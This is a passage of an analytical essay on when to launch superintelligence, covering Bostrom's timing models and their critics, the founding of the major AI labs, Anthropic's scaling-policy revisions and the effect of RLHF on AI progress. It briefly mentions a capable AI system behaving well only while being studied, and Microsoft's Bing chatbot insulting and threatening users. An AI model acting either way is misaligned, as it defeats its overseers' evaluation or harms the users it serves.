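| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

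In the column for a 50% risk, very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, and the longest waits come at rates in between. At 1% a year, halving the risk would take about 69 years, and most people alive today would be dead by then. At 90% a year, researchers would remove nearly all the risk within two years, so further delay would bring little benefit.

The last column is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. With a 99% risk and very slow progress, Bostrom's model gives a halt of several decades, or a permanent one if there is no progress at all. They could therefore accept his whole method and still want their treaty.

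Bostrom then adds discounting, which means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, the later centuries of a very long life count for almost nothing, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight, so people should wait longer. With a 50% risk falling by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. But if life after AGI would be much better as well as longer, people who discount the future also have a reason to start that life sooner. When Bostrom assumes it is twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

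In Bostrom's formula, the prospect of a better life after superintelligence shortens the optimal wait only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and safety improving by 10% a year, launching immediately is never optimal when the risk is above about 34%, however good that life would be, because people can still improve their chances of reaching it by waiting.

Most people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by making each additional year worth slightly less than the last, which lengthens most waits slightly. Even then, if the risk starts at 50% and safety improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 21%. In most of these models, the best time to launch comes before AI is safe.

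### What the model makes of Marta's pause

Marta, the campaigner from the first section, thinks ten years of research would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. On Bostrom's impersonal view from 2003, this easily justifies the wait, since a reduction of ten percentage points would justify a delay of 100 million years. But in his 2026 model, delaying the launch by ten years lowers people's average remaining lifespan from 1,120 years to about 990, because 22% of them die before the launch.

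That 22% is much too high because Bostrom gives everyone the same yearly risk of death, 1 in 40. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will not die for decades. At his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years, which is less than 8% of the world's population. With that number, Marta's pause gives about 1,170 years, which is better than launching now. The same correction lengthens the table's eight-month wait to roughly ten years. Several of the shortest delays come from giving everyone the same risk of death, though a person-affecting view still favours more speed than an impersonal one.

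The simplification also leaves out how much people's interests differ. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after superintelligence, so they lose very little by waiting a year. For someone with ten years left, and with safety improving by 10% a year, launching is the better choice under the formula at any risk below about 48%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should want to move faster than the basic model implies.

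### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time it takes to develop AGI from any pause between developing it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5 or 10%, and eventually 2%. After 16 months, it has fallen by almost half. The best pause therefore usually lasts from a few months to a few years and comes after AGI has been developed.

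Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could speed up the period before AGI. Suppose AGI is five years away, risk falls by 5% a year until then, and an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk. The best plan in the model, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to get AGI at once, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

Reaching AGI sooner raises the risk of extinction in that scenario. People who let AGI arrive on schedule and then paused for 1.3 years would launch superintelligence at a risk of about 20%, while those who skipped the five years would launch at about 26%. *Astronomical Waste* implies that a utilitarian with an impersonal view should refuse to accept six more percentage points of extinction risk to get superintelligence five years sooner.

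Nobody has yet observed the burst of safety progress that is assumed to follow AGI. It might not happen if a capable system learns to behave well while being studied, or if its developers are too busy competing to study it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 445*, suggested that critics might compare pausing at the last moment to catching a falling knife, where grabbing too early hurts and grabbing too late misses.

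Bostrom knows that a pause is hard to arrange. He prefers pauses in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because they need no new authority and end when a rival catches up. But he says that the leader is only a few months ahead, which is too short a lead for many of the pauses that are optimal in his model. He sees some hope in a deal between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

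Bostrom is much more worried about a long government ban. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It might drive the work into military or secret programmes, or leave an overhang that makes progress more abrupt when the ban ends. His greatest concern about a tightly enforced worldwide ban is that it could become permanent, since AI development could not continue anywhere. These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them and does not include them in his calculations. He says that the models alone do not support any particular policy.

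### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of people who die. A LessWrong reader used this to argue that if a 97% chance that everyone dies is worth taking, then so is a scheme that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 years, slightly more than 40. Almost everybody would find the scheme monstrous, yet anyone who cares even a little about future generations should think the original gamble is worse, because the scheme leaves survivors who can have children.

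Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only whether launching raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis. His later models include some factors that the simple one leaves out. He also suggested that the scheme would be very unequal, and that actively killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the results are the same.

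The reply addresses the 97% figure but not most of the objection. Bostrom's more cautious models still favour launching at risks of around 20% in many cases, and few people would agree to kill one person in five to give the rest much longer lives. Distinguishing between killing people and allowing them to die does not do much to answer the objection either, because launching a superintelligence is an act that could itself kill people.

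The same reader worried that the model would postpone the launch forever, because each year there would be a new population with 40 years left to live. This objection fails because the best time to launch depends on when the risk falls to a certain level, and the risk keeps falling regardless of who is alive.

### People who care about more than their own lifespan

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a count of healthy years leaves out things ordinary people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. A patient considering surgery can weigh such wishes, but Bostrom's calculation does not include them.

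Bostrom answered that he had considered people's love for their families. He thinks its effects roughly cancel, because love for grandchildren is a reason to want a later launch and love for parents is a reason to want an earlier one. He said the wish for humanity to continue belongs in an impersonal analysis, which he has not done. He would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, like a party in a "moral parliament", and that philosophers can make progress by working out one part at a time.

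Leaving out future generations is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the results depend heavily on that choice. Another commenter adapted the basic model to people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years. In every case in Bostrom's table, the best launch date was at least four years later than before.

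Another critic on LessWrong thought the person-affecting view too implausible to be worth exploring, since earlier generations who followed it would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, so the impersonal view describes their behaviour even less well. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. That seems right, and the 10% test shows how much the difference matters.

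The model also includes no outcome worse than death. Several readers feared one, such as a few people using an obedient superintelligence to enslave everyone else. If such an outcome replaced extinction in the simple model and were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would drop from 97% to about 49%.

Others asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom examines a case in which medicine lowers death rates before AGI is deployed and finds that waiting longer is then best, but he does not estimate how likely this case is. In the comments he agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be a good reason to wait. However, he noted that medicine had made slow progress against ageing and that very few people have chosen to be frozen.

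### Häggström's charge of accelerationism

Olle Häggström, who had praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, was dismayed by the paper. He has long counted Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of arguing for accelerationism, which Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Häggström expects Bostrom to answer critics by saying that his results only reflect one ethical view. He regards this as a way to avoid responsibility, because a researcher chooses which analysis to publish now and which to leave for a future that may never come. Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's people. He has nightmares about policymakers reading the paper and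 is particularly worried about its effect on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Bostrom had already partly answered Kulveit on consent. He compared his work to calculating the odds of surgery, which can inform a patient's decision while leaving it to the patient. He also expects far-from-ideal processes to determine when superintelligence arrives, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to nudge them. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed, Bostrom admitted that this was plausible and said he had no talent for staying "on message".

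"Accelerationist" accurately describes Bostrom's view of the period before AGI, which he would often like to shorten, but it poorly describes what he wants afterwards. Few accelerationists would ask a company that had just built AGI to hold it back for more than a year, or want to wait 14 years because the risk was 80%. Bostrom also never claims the danger is small.

### Whether Bostrom changed his mind

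*Astronomical Waste* already contained the argument for speed. Near the end, Bostrom considered a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway. Such a person needs humanity to survive, but also needs advanced technology to arrive before the people now alive die of old age. He concluded that they should "emphasize speed of technological development" and balance the risk of extinction against the risk that the technology arrives too late. *Superintelligence* makes the same point in a short section. Bostrom ended that book by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective".

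The 2026 models therefore quantify a point Bostrom had made 23 years earlier. He had also planned an impersonal analysis, but told LessWrong readers that he had set it aside because of length and that it "might never get done". He added that if people could somehow become safe, individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

Bostrom's emphasis has changed. In the working paper, he wrote that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The LessWrong version says "becomes plausible", which suits the evidence better. He ends both versions with practical advice to move quickly towards AGI but does not always attach the person-affecting condition to it, so readers who took this advice for his overall opinion had some reason to.

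Bostrom's method can give a rough version of the missing analysis. On an impersonal view, the danger in waiting comes from other existential risks rather than from individual deaths. Suppose those risks total 0.1% a year, and that AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Replacing the death rate with 0.1% gives a launch after about 29 years, when AI risk is just under 1%. With the same assumptions about AI risk, the person-affecting model gave a launch after eight months.

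However, a halt planned for 29 years might never end, and a permanent halt would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. With these figures, humanity has about a 96% chance of a good outcome if it waits 29 years and the halt then ends, compared with 81% if it launches after eight months. The long wait is therefore better unless the halt has more than about a 15% chance of becoming permanent. Bostrom takes that danger seriously, but he has not said how likely he thinks it is.

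## DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies founded over worries about AI

Bostrom would like the leading AI developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, but only a leader that worries about catastrophe is likely to do so. Founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all said they had this worry, and it helped motivate them to start the companies. They also had other motives, such as curing diseases, and all three companies became large businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic were each founded partly in response to an older company.

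### The three foundings

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Shortly before DeepMind started, he suggested in an online comment that an organisation could back several promising AGI teams, as a venture capital firm backs start-ups, while developing ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible. In an interview with LessWrong, Legg called AI the "no.1 risk for this century", according to a news article excerpted in *LessWrong and AI risk mentioned in a Business Insider*. At the end of 2011 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI, and the average of his forecast was 2028.

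Legg also warned people who wanted to work for him. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future. Hassabis has said that as superintelligence gets close, the best course might be to stop improving performance and analyse the systems in minute detail, with help from mathematicians such as Terence Tao. A developer could do this only if it were far enough ahead of its competitors to stop.

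MIRI had a small part in DeepMind's beginnings. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI ran under its earlier name.

By 2015 Google owned DeepMind, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk did not want Google to be the only company with a serious chance of building AGI. Altman wrote on his blog that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December they and several researchers announced OpenAI, then a nonprofit. They wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly".

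Musk and Altman proposed to spread AI widely so that no single company or person would control it. That might prevent a tyranny, but it does little to reduce the risk of an AI that nobody can control, and it gives more people the chance to build one.

Dario Amodei moved from biology to AI in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that he soon saw serious risks as well and wondered whether to work in the field at all. At OpenAI, he and several colleagues worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model will improve when developers make it larger and train it on more data. They then led the training of GPT-3. A group of them, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, left to found Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said they shared the belief that larger models would keep getting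 better but that scaling alone would not make them safe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that AI might have as much impact as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and that "we aren't confident it will go well".

### The argument for taking part

Together, the founders' reasons form an argument that many safety researchers have given for joining these companies. Someone will build AGI, and its danger will depend on how careful the builder is. Researchers can do much of the necessary safety work only on the most capable models. A company that builds such models can also set standards that its rivals will follow. The conclusion is that people who worry about AI should help build it.

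The argument in Altman's email depends on the claim that AGI is coming anyway. Anthropic took a similar view in 2023, when it wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. A treaty that held would refute the claim, as would evidence that progress depends on a fairly small group of people who could refuse to do the work. If MIRI's treaty team is right about how few people have the necessary skills, AGI is inevitable only as long as those people keep choosing to build it. The claim also has to be about when AGI will arrive, since even if AGI is inevitable, worried founders who raise money for it could bring it ten years sooner.

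Amodei thinks the risk of disaster depends mostly on developers' choices, including how they train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He would be mistaken if alignment were so easy that careless developers also succeeded, or so hard that careful ones also failed. Anthropic allows for both possibilities. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, and not much depends on what Anthropic does. In its pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system far more capable than people, and Anthropic's task would be to gather evidence of this and warn others. Its caution as a developer matters most between these extremes. Independent tests could help show whether such caution makes a difference. If models from careful and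 careless companies misbehaved about equally often, the careful companies' efforts would not be achieving much.

Anthropic argues for studying frontier models partly because some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only with large models, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. Researchers need to learn how their methods change as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. *The Checklist*, a plan for Anthropic's safety work, treats a botched training run or a missed breakthrough in capabilities as a threat to safety research too.

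This case would fail if findings from smaller models usually carried over to larger ones, or if outsiders with good access did equally useful work. METR already tests models it did not build. Researchers who need to study the best models may not have to work for the company that makes them, and the company may not have to be first.

Some evidence supports the hope that a leading company can set norms. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023, which tied its precautions to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months. But publishing a framework is easy. The argument would be much weaker if rivals copied only the easy precautions, or if the leader dropped the demanding ones because nobody copied them. The hope is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI is coming anyway, because rivals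 so determined that nobody else's restraint could slow them are unlikely to adopt safety measures that would.

Tom, who joined an AI company and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, could check the argument with invented numbers. Suppose his employer has a one-in-four chance of building AGI first, and the risk would be 12% if it did. The company then lowers the overall risk by two percentage points, a quarter of the eight-point difference. But by competing, it may also make every developer hurry, including itself. If that adds *c* percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the company lowers the overall risk only when *c* is less than two. Nobody has measured *c*, and Tom's employer has an obvious interest in believing that it is small.

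### Open Philanthropy buys a seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, paid over three years. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy received no shares in OpenAI.

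Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit of its grant to come from its involvement with OpenAI, not from the money. It wanted to get close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

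Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By the time Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, OpenAI had said that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

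Open Philanthropy also disclosed conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", without saying which advisers it meant. The disclosure let readers see these connections, but it did not make the judgement more independent.

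Critics objected within weeks. Hoffman, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, OpenAI must instead have wanted the approval of a prominent funder of safety work. But the money was probably not trivial. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of its budget. OpenAI may well have valued both the money and the approval.

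Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also said the grant differed from ordinary support for OpenAI because it gave Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions.

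Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, thinks that without its grant to OpenAI, the company would most likely have raised its next round of money and created its for-profit arm somewhat sooner. He sees practically no chance that OpenAI would never have started. That seems right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old at the time of the grant, but it does not answer critics who think the grant helped OpenAI move faster or encouraged talented people to work there.

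Karnofsky gave up the OpenAI board seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but investors and most of the staff revolted, and he returned within five days. Toner then lost her seat. Some critics conclude that the seat never carried real power. Defenders reply that outside observers thought the dismissal might last, and that people would judge the grant very differently if it had.

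Open Philanthropy asked in 2017 whether the partnership would produce "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Outsiders still cannot tell whether it did, because directors rarely make their discussions public. But the 2023 revolt suggests that, by then, whoever could take the staff and investors elsewhere had more power than a majority of the board.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

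In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Waiting put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took most of the early users. One company's restraint could also achieve little, since the public still got a capable chatbot that year.

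Anthropic argued openly that it had to build models at the frontier, and it promised only to be "thoughtful" about showing off new capabilities, but some people understood it to be promising more restraint. After the release of Claude 3 in March 2024, which Anthropic presented as better than its rivals on many tests, the writer Gwern Branwen described an October 2022 conversation with Amodei. Branwen had understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, so that it would not drive the race. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, had a similar understanding.

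Anthropic told other investors something different. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic fundraising document that described plans for a model ten times more capable than any then in existence. According to the document, the companies that trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That ambition is hard to reconcile with a policy of coming second, although a company could in theory train the best model and not release it. The evidence for the supposed promise about releases is people's memories of private conversations, so nobody can say for certain that Anthropic broke it.

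In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic accepted that it would have to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, in wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

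Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped this commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It says that if one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, those others would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

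The new policy adds regular risk reports, with outside review, and a public list of safety goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place, but describes its analysts' first reaction as "rather negative". People who felt misled objected more strongly. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, recalled that Anthropic employees had spoken of revising the policy as they learned more, but had never said that the policy depended on what other companies did. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

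Anthropic's argument is reasonable, and Tom gives the same one against a pause. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the original promise, and could have made the same argument then. The change also weakens the case that a leading company can set norms, because rivals had copied the form of Anthropic's policy but not enough of its substance for Anthropic to feel safe keeping the most demanding part.

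Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. Anthropic also promises that if all competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments, it will match their precautions and delay until it has done so.

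A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings progress equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace would bring two years' progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

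This is close to the pause that Bostrom prefers, and short leads limit it in the same way. Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence that nobody else will catch up soon, and the promise ends when somebody does. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to the company.

As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed this version as current. By then its Claude models were among the strongest available to the public, along with those of OpenAI and Google, so the company was helping to set the frontier, whatever its earlier hopes. In November, shortly before selling shares to the public, it announced that it had activated part of the scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The Future of Life Institute,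 a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build better AI. The same month, Amodei delayed training the company's next model by at least six weeks.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI companies closely, finds Anthropic frustrating. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he writes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Anyone who believes that alignment is difficult but achievable with Anthropic's methods has good reason to admire the company. On MIRI's view, even a well-run company using those methods would fail.

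### Whether fear of AI fed the race

In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, because he had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the way these companies were founded partly supports his claim. The people most willing to invest in superintelligence were those who had taken it seriously before most academics did. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

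Ilya Sutskever continued the pattern in 2024, when he left his post as OpenAI's chief scientist to start another company devoted to safe superintelligence. A commenter on *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc* asked whether it was becoming a habit for someone to leave an AI company to start a safer one, only for market pressure to take over and the race to gain another competitor.

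Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, co-author of *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, give a broader explanation in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians wanted to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, singularitarians wanted to bring about superintelligence, and cosmists hoped to spread intelligence through space. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a vision of technological utopia, and that this vision drives the pursuit of AGI. They trace the vision to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, whose supporters also wanted to improve the human species.

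Gebru and Torres group people who fear AGI with people who want it quickly, because both treat AGI as the most important thing in history and attract money and talent to it. They say the companies use data without permission, depend on badly paid workers and sell biased systems, and that talk of saving humanity helps them avoid responsibility. They also argue that nobody can properly test whether a system meant to do everything is safe, because engineers test a product against a description of what it is for, and such a system has none. They want developers to build systems for particular tasks instead.

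This account is strong on the history of money and people, but the link to eugenics is less informative about AI. An idea with ugly origins can still be true, and a forecast that misaligned AI might kill everyone has to be judged on evidence about AI. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, replying in 2023 to an earlier version of the critique, compared it to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that futurism also has a long left-wing tradition, which the acronym obscures.

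Membership in the bundle also predicts too little about what a group wants. MIRI comes from its core and seeks a worldwide ban on superintelligence, while Anthropic has drawn on many of the same ideas and donors to build some of the world's most capable models. MIRI and the two critics would both allow specialised systems, and both doubt that anyone can check a general one.

Some objections to the companies do not depend on where their founders' ideas came from. Häggström fears that Amodei, who speaks of leading humanity through a dangerous passage, might launch a superintelligence without asking everyone else for informed consent, which a founder with no interest in transhumanism could also do.

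### What would have happened without them

AI would have advanced without these three companies. Researchers at the University of Toronto started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and a team at Google invented the transformer in 2017. Google, Meta and several Chinese companies had plenty of money and commercial reasons to build large models.

The founders still seem to have made the AI race start sooner. OpenAI bet most heavily on scaling, and the people who made that bet later founded Anthropic. Google already had a capable conversational model in 2021 but announced a public chatbot only in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited longer, and investors might have been slower to put vast sums into AI. The race plausibly started a few years earlier because of these founders, though this can't be tested.

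Those years would have been valuable only if people had used them. Without the companies, fewer safety researchers would have had large models to study, and the chief executives of the leading developers might never have thought about extinction. So it is fair for Karnofsky to make the comparison with the company that would have existed instead. But the comparison is also convenient for defenders, who can imagine that company to be as reckless as they need.

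OpenAI's founding had another downside, which Tom's calculation leaves out. Hassabis planned to stop near superintelligence and study it, which required a long lead over competitors, and in 2015 DeepMind may have had one. Musk and Altman did not trust Google to use that lead well, and they may have been right. But by creating a rival they made it harder for DeepMind to stop, and the OpenAI researchers who later left to create Anthropic made it harder for OpenAI to stop as well.

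## Safety research that also advances capabilities

Safety research can speed up AI progress because work that makes a model safer often makes it more useful. A model that does what its users intend is a better product, and developers can use a test for a dangerous ability to measure their progress towards it. In surveys, many alignment researchers say that safety and capabilities work are compatible, but the community has argued for years about particular projects.

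### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. At that stage, it may respond to a question with more questions, because people often write lists of questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more helpful.

Developers usually start by getting people to write good answers for the model to imitate. The model then produces several answers to each of many new questions, and people choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

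1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. The language model then answers more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for strange answers.

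The method appealed to alignment researchers because nobody can write a formula for what people want, but people can often recognise a good answer. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. When he began, most researchers he spoke to thought that human judgements were too expensive to train AI on. He hoped to prove them wrong and interest them in the harder problem of how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot judge. In an early experiment, a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 human choices between short video clips.

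RLHF turned out to be commercially valuable. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The company then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which had about 100 million monthly users within two months.

### How much it sped things up

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He made a "wild" guess that he was among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during the years he worked on RLHF and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

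He thought the effect was small because imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He also doubted that keeping models unhelpful was a sensible way to delay AI, and compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people would hate taxes more. If the delay worked, he argued, it would create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest in it more abruptly.

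Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF because he saw no other substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, and that ChatGPT attracted attention mainly because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good language models had become.

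Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than they first seemed. Habryka was counting AI investment very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so a $10 billion increase was only 2–5% of it. Christiano estimated that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that the whole ChatGPT release brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate for the release was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected more of the new money to go directly towards AGI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF sped up AGI by at least four to eight weeks. The few days in Christiano's post refer only to his own contribution, so they are not directly comparable with Habryka's figure for RLHF.

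Two comparisons offer some evidence about how much RLHF mattered. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate highly rated answers and a later one with a reward model. Christiano had seen tests in which the later version was only modestly better, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in early 2023 and notorious for insulting and threatening users. Microsoft had apparently not used RLHF, and he concluded that companies could not sell a chatbot without it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly, because it repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF. Both comparisons fit the idea that RLHF did more to prevent embarrassing answers than to improve good ones, though preventing embarrassing answers would still matter a lot to a large company.

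A different critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference. Christiano replied that the main effect anyone has in science is to make things happen sooner. That is a fair reply, but it also means that his work made whatever harm RLHF does happen sooner.

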